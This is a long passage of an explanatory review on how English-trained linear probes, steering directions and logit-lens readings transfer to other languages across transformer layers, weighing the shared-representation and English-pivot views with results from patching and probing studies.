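# At which layers do English-trained probes and steering directions work in other languages?

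## What is measured at each layer

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the text in a stack of similar steps, called layers. Between layers, the text is represented only as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers fit simple classifiers, called probes, to these activations to read properties that may not appear in the output, such as whether a statement is true or whether the coming answer will be correct. They also add vectors to the activations to change what the model writes, which is called steering. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* that most of this work uses English text. Whether an English-trained probe still works on Thai or Swahili depends a good deal on the layer. Most reports find that transfer is best in the middle of the network and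 worst at its two ends.

### The residual stream and relative depth

The models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea that the course notes of the Bau Lab trace to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the vector after layer ℓ as the sum of everything up to that point:

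h(ℓ) = e + a(1) + f(1) + … + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here e is the token's input embedding (the fixed vector the model has learned for it), and a and f are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The activation at layer ℓ is h(ℓ), a vector with between one thousand and a few thousand coordinates in the models that Li and colleagues tested.

Comparisons between models use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, because layer 14 is near the end of a 16-layer model but less than a third of the way through a 48-layer one. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, read layer 14 in two 32-layer models and layer 21 in a 48-layer model, all at a relative depth of 0.44. They number the first layer 0, whereas Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, use 0 for the embedding and so have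 one more reading than the model has layers. An error of one layer matters little in a deep model, but in a 16-layer model it changes a peak's relative depth by 0.06.

### Probes, steering directions and the logit lens

A linear probe is a weight vector w and a constant b, which turn an activation into a score:

s(h) = w · h + b

For a yes-or-no property the probe answers yes when the score is above a threshold, usually 0. Li and colleagues fit w by logistic regression, which minimises

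−(1/n) Σ [ y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)) ] + (λ/2n) ‖w‖²

where y is the label (1 or 0), σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the last term keeps the weights small. When the property is a number, ridge regression does the same job by minimising Σ (y − s)² + α‖w‖². Paganelli and colleagues use it to predict what share of a model's sampled answers to a maths problem will be right, and Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, to predict how hard the problem is.

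The usual steering direction is simpler still. Average the activations of the texts that have the property (μ₁), average those of the texts that lack it (μ₀), and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Steering adds γv to h(ℓ) while the model runs, where γ sets the strength. A probe's w and the difference of means v can point in different directions. The classical best linear separator, Fisher's discriminant, is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance within each class, so it tilts away from directions in which the examples vary widely. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions running from that separator to v and tested each for both probing and steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three of their models, the best direction for steering was closer to v than the best direction for probing. A result about probes therefore may not hold for steering, even within one language.

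The logit lens needs no training at all. A model ends by normalising the last activation and multiplying it by an output matrix W, which gives one number (a logit) per vocabulary token. The lens applies the same two operations early:

p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(h(ℓ)) )

The tokens with the highest p(ℓ) are those the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, use the lens to look for English words among these tokens while the model processes non-English text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens yields no plausible predictions for some models, including the multilingual BLOOM, and attributes this to changes in how features are represented from layer to layer. If the lens finds no plausible tokens at some layer, this may mean only that W does not fit the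 representations there.

Probe and lens readings don't show that the model uses the information they detect. To test this, researchers use steering or activation patching, which involves copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### The transfer test

Cross-lingual transfer is how well a probe or steering direction fitted in one language works when applied unchanged to another.

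1. Collect labelled texts in several languages, and set part of them aside for testing.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at every layer.
3. At one layer, fit a probe on the English training texts.
4. Apply it, with the same w, b and threshold, to the test texts of each of the other languages.
5. Repeat with each language in turn as the training language, and then at every other layer.

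The measurements at each layer form a matrix. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026), the entry M(s, t) is the performance of the probe trained on source language s and tested on target language t. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with true and false premises in eight languages, which gives 64 entries per layer. At the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where transfer was best on average, the English probe classified 89% of the English questions and 79% of the Khmer ones correctly.

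If a problem is in the English training set and its Thai translation is in the test set, a probe can score well because it was trained on the same problem. To prevent this leakage, Civelli and colleagues and Paganelli and colleagues put all translations of a problem in the same set. Bernardelle and colleagues use queries and documents originally written in each language instead of translations, but then the content changes along with the language.

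The diagonal of the matrix gives same-language performance, which is needed to interpret the off-diagonal entries. Li and colleagues found that probes trained and tested in the same language, on Qwen-7B's activations for statements about cities, reached 99% accuracy in English but 45% in Oriya, which is below chance. An English probe's failure on Oriya in that model is therefore not evidence about whether the two languages share a representation, since there is no sign of a linearly readable one in Oriya. Including such languages can also distort a general conclusion. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) covers grammatical agreement in 17 languages and relates transfer to how different two languages are in syntax. The correlation is −0.66 over all languages but −0.47 without the four whose own probes are no better than chance, which halves the variance explained.

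### Offset and rotation

Even when a property is readable in both languages, the English probe can fail in two ways. An example with two coordinates is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose that in English, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The English probe reads the first coordinate and calls a statement true if it is above 0. In a second language, both groups are shifted two units to the right, so the probe calls every statement true. In a third, the groups are rotated by 90 degrees around the origin, so the first coordinate is 0 for both and no longer separates them.

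| Language | True | False | Probe scores | Accuracy | AUROC | μ₁ − μ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 100% | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Second (offset) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 50% | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Third (rotation) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 50% | 0.5 | (0, 2) |

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. In the second language, the probe labels every statement true, so half its answers are wrong, but its AUROC is 1 because every true statement scores higher than every false one. This language differs from English by an offset, a constant difference between their mean activations, and subtracting (2, 0) corrects all the errors. In the third language, the probe gives true and false statements the same score, so its AUROC is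 0.5. Adding a constant vector changes both scores equally, so no shift can separate them. A probe on the second coordinate would separate them perfectly, but the English probe gives that coordinate no weight.

An offset harms a probe only through its component along w. If the second language had moved by (0, 2), the scores would not have changed, so a large distance between two languages' means does not by itself mean that a probe will fail. The last column matters for steering. A constant added to every activation cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so an offset can ruin a probe's threshold without changing the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker use the same cancellation when they transfer directions between models.

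The standard correction for an offset is to add the source language's mean minus the target language's mean to every target activation, which requires no labels or translations. For a rotation, it is to fit a linear map from target to source activations on translated pairs. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the shift recovered much of the lost accuracy and the map nearly all of it, so real languages seem to differ in both ways. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used only a rotation, fitted between separately trained English and French models, and matched 98% of items to their counterparts at layer 8.

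Rotation can be measured directly as the cosine between the probe vectors of two languages. Li and colleagues did this on hotel reviews in Qwen-1.8B. The cosine with English was above 0.6 at most layers for German and French, and typically below 0.3 for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya. The low values are hard to interpret because, with about 800 training texts and 2,048 coordinates, many different probe vectors fit equally well. On the cities data, the probes for those three languages also scored below chance, so their vectors are mostly noise.

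### Why the choice of measure can move the best layer

Accuracy depends on where the threshold falls, as do F1 (which combines the share of yes-answers that are right with the share of true cases found) and Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), so an offset lowers all three. AUROC and Spearman's correlation (which compares the ranking by score with the true ranking) depend only on the order of the scores, so an offset doesn't change them within one target language. It can change them when languages are pooled. In the example above, a false statement in the second language scores 1, the same as a true one in English, and AUROC over the two languages together drops to 0.875.

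Suppose that at layer A of an imaginary model, another language is offset from English by (2, 0) with no rotation, while at layer B it has no offset but its encoding is rotated by 45 degrees. At both layers, statements scatter around their points with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so the English probe is no longer perfect even on English (84% accuracy, AUROC 0.92). On the other language, it has 58% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.92 at layer A, and 76% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.84 at layer B. The same activations therefore show better transfer at layer B when scored by accuracy, but at layer A when scored by AUROC.

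Xiao and colleagues report accuracy, Bernardelle and colleagues report kappa, Civelli and colleagues report Spearman's correlation, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC. This difference in metrics alone could explain some of the disagreement about which layers transfer best.

The gap between order and threshold also appears outside toy examples. When Paganelli and colleagues applied English probes to nine other languages in Qwen3-4B, AUROC was 0.729, slightly below the 0.758 for probes trained in each target language. But the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.125, four times the 0.031 for the target-language probes. A change of style can also cause this problem. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a threshold tuned on one register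 of medical text does not carry over to another, even where AUROC does.

### Last-token and mean-pooled readings

A text has one activation vector per token at each layer, but a probe takes a single vector as input. A last-token reading uses the vector at the final position. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position can draw on the whole text. A mean-pooled reading averages the vectors at all positions. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging preserves signals spread across many tokens and dilutes those active in only a few.

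The choice between last-token readings and mean pooling can matter more for transfer across languages than for performance within one. Xiao and colleagues got 86.8% accuracy within a language from last-token readings and 86.1% from mean pooling, but 84.0% and 79.5% across languages. Last-token readings are not always better. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) finds mean pooling better for vectors meant to capture which language a text is in, since the last token is often punctuation. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds last-token readings unstable from model to model.

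Before the first layer, the final position holds only its own token's embedding. If the prompt ends in a fixed chat-format marker, that embedding is identical for every text in every language, so a last-token probe cannot read anything from it. A poor score at depth 0 is then not evidence about languages, and the scores on the diagonal of the matrix will be just as poor.

### Three views of the middle-layer peak

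One view holds that the middle layers represent meaning in a language-neutral way, so a probe trained on English also works in other languages. A second view, the English pivot, holds that the middle layers process other languages through representations closer to English than to the input language. A third holds that the layers where transfer works best vary with the model, the property and the measurement method, rather than falling in a fixed middle range.

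## The view that middle layers hold one representation for all languages

According to this view, a model's first layers turn words of any language into a representation of their meaning, the middle layers compute with that representation, and the last layers turn the result into words of one language. Activations in the first and last layers depend heavily on the input or output language, so an English-trained probe does worse on other languages there.

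### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states the view formally. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates knowledge that arrives separately through sight, hearing and other channels. Wu and colleagues argue that training leads a language model to develop a single shared space rather than reserve a separate part of its activation space for each language, because texts in different languages express many of the same meanings and sharing makes better use of limited capacity.

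Let M(x) be the activation for text x at a middle layer, and let sim be cosine similarity. For an English sentence x, its Chinese translation x′ and an unrelated Chinese sentence u, the hypothesis is

sim( M(x), M(x′) ) > sim( M(x), M(u) )

The claim is comparative because unrelated texts can also have activations with high cosine similarity. It is also fairly weak, because the inequality can hold even if every Chinese sentence differs from its English counterpart by the same offset, which M(x′) and M(u) would both contain. An English probe's threshold can therefore fail on Chinese at a layer where the inequality holds.

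Wu and colleagues ran the test on 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs, using last-token activations from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs from that of true translations. The difference was largest in the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, and of Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. BLOOM showed the same pattern, although its training data has no dominant language. So middle layers seem to represent translations similarly even in a model without a dominant training language.

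The second part of the hypothesis, which overlaps with the English pivot, is that when one language dominates training, the shared space lies close to that language's output tokens. Under the logit lens, BLOOM's representations were not clearly close to any one language. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because the lens is known to work badly on BLOOM and the nearest tokens Wu and colleagues found were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

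### Concept plus language

What would a shared representation have to look like for an English probe to work without any correction? Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give a simple form. They suppose that the activation for a concept C in language ℓ is a sum of two parts,

h = z(C) + z(ℓ)

where the concept part and the language part lie in perpendicular subspaces. "Cat" and "chat" then have the same z(C) and differ only in z(ℓ).

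Under this form, z(ℓ) never changes in English training data, so any weight the probe gives to the language subspace adds the same constant to every score. The constant b can add the same amount without penalty, so the penalty on large weights pushes the unnecessary weight to zero. The trained probe therefore depends only on z(C), and its scores carry over to every other language. If the two subspaces are not quite perpendicular, switching language adds a constant offset to the scores. If switching language rotated the representation, the form would not hold at all. Xiao and colleagues still found a gap after subtracting the language means, which suggests that real models fit the form only approximately.

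The alternative is that a concept's representation is always specific to one language. Dumas and colleagues point out that translation would then require a separate mechanism for each pair of input and output languages. Eight languages would require 56 mechanisms, whereas a model with shared concepts needs only two per language, one to map into the shared space and one to map out of it.

### Probes for false premises

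Xiao and colleagues tested whether probes could detect, from a model's last-token activations, that a question rests on a false assumption. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" rests on one because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Annotators reversed the premise of every question in an existing English set, so each question has a partner on the same topic with the opposite label, and recognising the topic gives a probe little help in predicting the label. GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations.

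In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, average transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, or relative depths of 0.11 and 0.68. In a smaller comparison with only English, Thai and Chinese, transfer accuracy was 53% at layer 4, barely above chance, then 66% at layer 5, 85% at layer 17 and 86% at layer 18. Same-language probes did much better than transferred ones in the lowest layers. This suggests that some information about whether the premise is false is already readable in each language at those layers, but a probe trained on one language doesn't detect it in another.

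Transfer followed the same general pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was poor in the earliest layers, peaked in the middle for Llama and somewhat later for Qwen, and fell in the final layers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the languages converge on a "unified knowledge space".

They support this with a plot of layer 19 representations of true and false statements in eight languages, most of them European. They fitted one discriminant to separate the languages, another to separate combinations of topic and truth, and a third to separate true from false, then plotted the statements along the resulting axes. The languages formed parallel clouds, each divided into true and false in the same way, as they would if each representation were the sum of a concept part and a language part. But the truth axis was fitted to pooled data from all eight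 languages, which favors a direction that works for all of them. The plot therefore shows that a common direction exists, but it doesn't show that each language's own best direction is the same.

Probes also transferred better from Khmer than to it. Khmer probes worked about equally well on every language, but probes trained on any other language did worst on Khmer. Even at layer 19, the English probe lost ten points there. Xiao and colleagues infer that English activations contain the features needed for Khmer but not the reverse. They report that capturing 95% of the variance takes 116 dimensions in English and 103 in Khmer. On this account, an English probe could pick up distinctions that are absent in Khmer.

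Part of the asymmetry is probably due to the model's weaker Khmer, which makes Khmer questions harder to classify with any probe, including one trained on Khmer. Even if two languages share a direction perfectly, probes trained on either one will score lower on the language whose activations scatter more widely around it. This would produce the low scores on Khmer without any difference in how the two languages encode a false premise. Comparing the English-trained and Khmer-trained probes on Khmer questions would help to separate this explanation from a difference in encoding, but the fall from 89% to 79% compares scores on two different languages.

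### Probes for difficulty

Civelli and colleagues trained ridge probes to predict how hard a maths problem is for people, a property further removed from the meaning of any particular word. They used 3,975 problems from American mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score between 0 and 1 estimated from how often people solved it. GPT-5.1 translated the problems into 20 other languages. The probes use the activation at the final prompt token, and the probe scores below are Spearman correlations.

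In LLaMA-3.1-8B, same-language probes did best near the end of the network and transferred probes did best about halfway. The other three models also had their transfer peak before their same-language peak. The January 2026 preprint and the version published that July give somewhat different layers:

| Model | Layers | Same-language correlation (published) | Transfer correlation (published) | Same-language peak, preprint / published | Transfer peak, preprint / published |
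|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 30.05 / 30.14 | 15.67 / 15.73 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.799 | 0.761 | 22.62 / 24.10 | 9.07 / 9.16 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.792 | 0.753 | 12.05 / 14.24 | 6.11 / 6.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.855 | 0.794 | 14.29 / 19.86 | 8.59 / 13.02 |

The layer numbers are fractional because they are averages of the best layer over language pairs. Civelli and colleagues interpret the results as two stages, in which the model first forms an estimate of difficulty that is the same in every language, and later layers refine it for each language. They call the earlier stage "shallow" in the text, but the caption of their main figure places the same peak in the middle layers. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the peak is at layer 15.73 of 32, a relative depth of 0.49, so "middle" is the better word, although the peak is shallow compared with layer 30.

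How far the exact layers can be trusted depends on how the researchers picked them. In the preprint, Civelli and colleagues chose the strength of the ridge penalty by its score on the "unseen split", which is the test data. The preprint's correlations for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.822 for same-language probes and 0.783 for transfer, are therefore slightly inflated. The published version chooses the penalty on a separate validation set, and both correlations drop slightly. However, it still picks the best layer by test score. For every pair of languages, the table takes the highest correlation that any layer reached on the test problems, then averages these maxima. No single layer would reach the table's transfer correlation of 0.775 unless all 420 pairs peaked at that layer.

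Picking the layer this way affects the height of a peak more than its position, but the position is also uncertain if the curve is flat. The same-language curve in LLaMA-3.1-8B is nearly flat, and its value at the best transfer layer is only 0.02 below its late peak. It would be more accurate to say that probes can read difficulty from the middle of the network onwards than to say that they read it best at layer 30. The early transfer peak is better supported, because transferred probes lose far more in the late layers. However, the new data split and the new way of choosing the penalty together moved the transfer peak in Qwen3-8B by more than four layers, while the halfway point in LLaMA-3.1-8B hardly moved.

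Some of the transfer could also come from the numbers and formulas in the maths problems. Most of these stay the same in translation, so part of the input consists of the same tokens in all 21 languages. If hard problems tend to contain certain kinds of formula, a probe could transfer well without any shared representation of the surrounding text. Civelli and colleagues found that text length and counts of numbers, operators and LaTeX symbols correlated with difficulty at 0.10 to 0.32 on average, well below the probes. But they tested each count separately, while a linear probe on several thousand coordinates can combine many cues, including which symbols occur. Problems written entirely in words would be a cleaner test. The false-premise questions are closer to that, and their transfer peaks at a later layer in Qwen2.5-7B.

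Because Spearman's correlation ignores offsets, the high transfer scores also show only that the order of difficulty carries over, not the predicted values.

### Patching concepts between languages

To test whether models use concepts shared across languages, Dumas and colleagues applied activation patching to single-word translation, mostly in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a word to translate. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded what the model predicted.

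With a patch at any of the first 12 layers, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. With a patch between about layers 12 and 16, it tended to answer "lemon" in Italian, and with a later patch, "book" in Italian. The patched vector carried the output language from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16, halfway through the 32 layers. Since patches between those layers changed the language but not the concept, the model can represent the two at least partly separately. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse.

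This result still fits a model that ties each concept to its input language and translates pair by pair. To rule that out, they patched an average. They collected activations for "book" at the last token of the word itself, from five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and different output languages, averaged them, and put the result in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If every activation has the form z(C) + z(ℓ), averaging leaves the concept part intact and blends only the language parts:

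(1/5) Σ h = z(C) + (1/5) Σ z(ℓ)

Averaging activations from prompts in different languages made the model more likely to produce the Chinese word for "book" than using an activation from a single prompt did. If concepts were tied to languages, no translation mechanism should be able to handle such an average. Averaging over several prompts that all used the same two languages brought no such gain, so the gain came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The German word *Schloss*, for example, can mean a castle or a lock, and the Spanish word shows which is meant.

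The improvement also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. In another experiment, the models wrote dictionary-style definitions from averaged activations about as well as they did when prompted with the word itself.

This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than any probe provides, but it only partly shows which layers hold them. The averaged patch replaces the activations at the chosen layer and at every layer above it. A patch that starts at layer 0 also supplies the averages for layers 1 to 31, so its success doesn't mean that layer 0 is language-neutral. The experiment does show that patching stops working after about layer 15, when the last token has begun to take up the concept from the earlier position. The averages that matter are probably those at and just after this point, which is consistent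 with a shared representation in the middle layers.

The concepts were also simple, with a common word in every language tested. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study concepts peculiar to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. One would expect a shared representation of "book" or "lemon" even in a model that represents less translatable ideas separately in each language.

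### Repairing wrong answers with English activations

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whole questions instead of single words. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 80% of the questions in Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, in English, but 69% in Italian and 55% in Thai and Hindi. For questions that the model gets right in English but wrong in another language, they asked whether it fails because its middle-layer representations have diverged from the English ones.

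Ravisankar and colleagues first tested whether alignment correlates with answering correctly in both languages. For example, a question about a story with two possible endings, in English and French, counts as aligned at a layer if each English version is closer to its own translation than to the French version with the other ending. They also used a stricter variant of this measure and a third measure based on the passages alone. In 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and measure, questions answered correctly in both languages were aligned more often than those answered correctly only in English. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of them, so this result is modest on its own.

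The second test ran the same question in English and Italian and copied the English activation into the Italian run at one layer. At the very last token, patching trivially succeeds near the top of the network, because replacing the final activation there amounts to reading off the English answer. Patching the token just before it points to the middle layers much more convincingly. Those patches did little in the first 13 layers, worked suddenly from layer 14, and lost most of their effect after about layer 25, when the Italian run's answer was already determined.

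For Italian, patching in the English activation at layer 14 corrected 102 of the 148 failures (68.9%). Some of those corrections might have come from the activation carrying only the answer letter, so Ravisankar and colleagues also patched in activations from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. These gave a correction rate 41.2 percentage points lower. About three-fifths of the original corrections therefore needed the meaning of the matching question, and the rest could have come from the letter alone. Results were similar in the other languages.

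The result supports the idea of a shared format in the sense that layers 15 to 32 of a run on Italian text can use an English activation to answer the question. If Italian and English had separate encodings at layer 14, the English vector should have been of little use to those later layers.

In a third kind of intervention, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it at a middle layer while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The English pair changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the equivalent Spanish or Chinese pair did, with little damage to fluency. They used activations from inside the network rather than the model's output vectors for the two words because the output vectors may already be aligned between languages, in which case success would not be evidence about the middle layers.

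### What a transfer peak leaves open

At a layer where transfer is high, the direction that separates the examples in English also separates them in the other language, but it may not be the best direction for that language. In the previous section's example, a rotation of 45 degrees lowered the English probe's accuracy by only eight points, so the ten-point fall from English to Khmer could come from a considerable rotation.

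Each probe also tests only one property. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and a model could encode false premises the same way in every language while encoding other properties separately for each. "One representation for all languages" covers much more than any of these experiments measured.

Even when a probe for a property transfers well between languages, the model may not act on that property. A probe can spot most false premises from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, but the chat version of the model handled only 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English and 20% in Vietnamese. A hint that the premise might be false raised these to 42% and 44%. Patching shows that models use middle-layer activations across languages for word meanings and reading comprehension, but this evidence does not cover false premises or maths difficulty, the properties on which the transfer curves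 are based.

The largest gap in this evidence is that a peak in the middle layers is consistent with either a language-neutral representation or an English one. If the middle layers turned Thai and Khmer into something close to English, an English-trained probe would work best there too. Xiao and colleagues present their curves as evidence that the model "thinks" in English or another anchor language between reading and writing, though they also describe a unified space. Dumas and colleagues averaged concepts over prompts that contained no English, but averaging would preserve a concept just as well if the activations had all moved towards English.

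Patching could test whether the middle layers are neutral between languages or close to English. Ravisankar and colleagues took all their replacement activations from English runs, which they list as a limitation. If the middle layers are neutral, activations from a correct French run should repair an Italian failure about as often as those from an English run. If the layers are close to English, the English activations should repair it more often.

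## The view that middle layers work close to English

On this view, English-trained probes transfer in the middle layers because activations from other languages resemble English ones there. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which decodes English words from the middle layers while models process other languages.

### English words inside Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained mostly on English internally translates other languages into English. They studied Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its training text is 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese portion is still about 2.6 billion tokens.

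Many tokens belong to more than one language ("an" is common in English, French and German), so the lens alone often can't show which language a model is predicting. To avoid this problem, Wendler and colleagues found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They then wrote prompts that each have one of these words as the obvious continuation. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves the Chinese blank. In a repetition prompt, the model has to copy a Chinese word, and in a cloze prompt, it has to fill in the missing name of something described in Chinese. At each layer, they applied the lens to the last token and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word (花) and its English translation ("flower").

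In the translation and cloze tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply. The Chinese word grew slowly and overtook it only near the end. For translation into Chinese in the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the lens spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.
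- In layers 41 to 70 (relative depths of 0.51 to 0.88), it concentrates on a few tokens, and the English word leads.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word leads.

Wendler and colleagues found the same order for German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The exception was repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose together with English. They suspect the vocabulary is responsible, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian. The detour through English seems smaller where a language has its own tokens.

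### A concept space that leans towards English

One could conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and back. Wendler and colleagues are more cautious, because the lens ignores any part of an activation that is perpendicular to the output vectors (the rows of W, one per token). To find out how much of an activation the lens can detect, they defined its token energy E:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens ÷ average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens

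Here u and u′ are output vectors. An activation as close to the output vectors as they are to one another has an energy of 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the lens's output switched from English to Chinese. Much of a middle-layer activation is therefore unrelated to the next token in any language.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers operate on abstract concepts, and that each concept lies closer to its English word than to its Chinese one because the model was trained on much more English. On this view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

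The bias towards English could be very small. A logit is the length of the activation times the length of the output vector times the cosine between them. After normalisation, the activations in this model have a length of about 90, and the output vectors have an average length of 1.52. For two tokens with output vectors of that length, a difference of 3 between their logits needs a difference in cosine of only

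3 / (90 × 1.52) ≈ 0.02

and the softmax turns it into a probability ratio of e³, or about 20. The English word can be twenty times as probable as the Chinese one even though the activation points almost equally towards both.

The lens compares an activation with output vectors, while a transferred probe depends on how activations from different input languages compare with each other. Suppose that "flower", "fleur" and "花" all led to exactly the same middle-layer activation, and that this activation lay nearest the output vector for "flower". The lens would show English for all three, but a French-trained probe would work as well as an English-trained one. The lens result is therefore compatible with the language-neutral view, and Wendler and colleagues' own interpretation combines that view with the view that middle layers work close to English.

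The lens also shows only what an activation implies about the next token. A false-premise probe detects a property of the question so far, and the model could encode that property differently in each language even while its next-token predictions pass through English.

### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues argue for a stronger version of the view, that models choose meaningful words in a space close to English. They collected 720 freely generated sentences from each of four larger models and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared under the lens at an earlier layer. For Mandarin text, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B.

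Gemma is the least multilingual of the four models and Aya the most, so broader training may reduce the reliance on English. Schut and colleagues note that this doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, which were both trained on plenty of French and German. They suggest that smaller models might rely on English more. But Aya relies on English least and is half the size of Llama, so size can't be the main factor.

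In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and determiners rarely did. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, for example, the lens showed "water" and "lake" before the French nouns, but no English version of "du" or "le".

Schut and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to testing whether English has a special role. For each of 72 target words, such as "animal", they computed separate steering directions from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They then added a direction while the model continued an open-ended prompt, together with a second vector that pushed it towards the desired output language. A trial succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word and stayed coherent. English directions generally worked best, even better than directions from the output language. They argue that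 directions from every language would work about equally well if the model's representation space were language-neutral.

That inference assumes that researchers can estimate the direction equally well in each language. A difference of means over a handful of sentences is noisy, probably more so in languages the model handles less well. In Llama-3.1-70B's vocabulary, the target words also average 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and just over 2 in Dutch, French and German. The extra tokens may spread a word's meaning over several positions. Either effect would give English an advantage even in a perfectly neutral space. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recomputing the directions from more and more sentences, since a gap due to noise should shrink and one due to an English-like space should remain. In Wu and colleagues' sentiment steering, Spanish and Chinese directions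 did about as well as English ones, which suggests that English's advantage is not large everywhere.

Directions for the same word in different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, especially in the early middle layers, but part of each direction was specific to its language. A shared concept with a language-specific rotation would produce this mixture.

Schut and colleagues also mixed, in varying proportions, the activations for the same fact in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues take this tendency as further evidence of an English-centred space. But the last layers determine the output language, so a preference for English could arise there without any English bias in the middle layers.

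### Models trained on less English

If English appears in Llama-2's middle layers because it dominates the training data, another language should appear there in a model trained on different data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, which was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

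When the output was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers used English, and Swallow's used a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's used mostly Japanese, with almost no English when the task was to repeat or fill in a Japanese word. Zhong and colleagues also tested French and Chinese outputs, which are minor languages in all three models. LLM-jp used mainly English when the output was French and mainly Japanese when it was Chinese. Swallow used both, with more English than Japanese. The preference for the language more closely related to the output did not hold in one case, where Swallow used more Japanese when translating Chinese into French than when translating French into Chinese.

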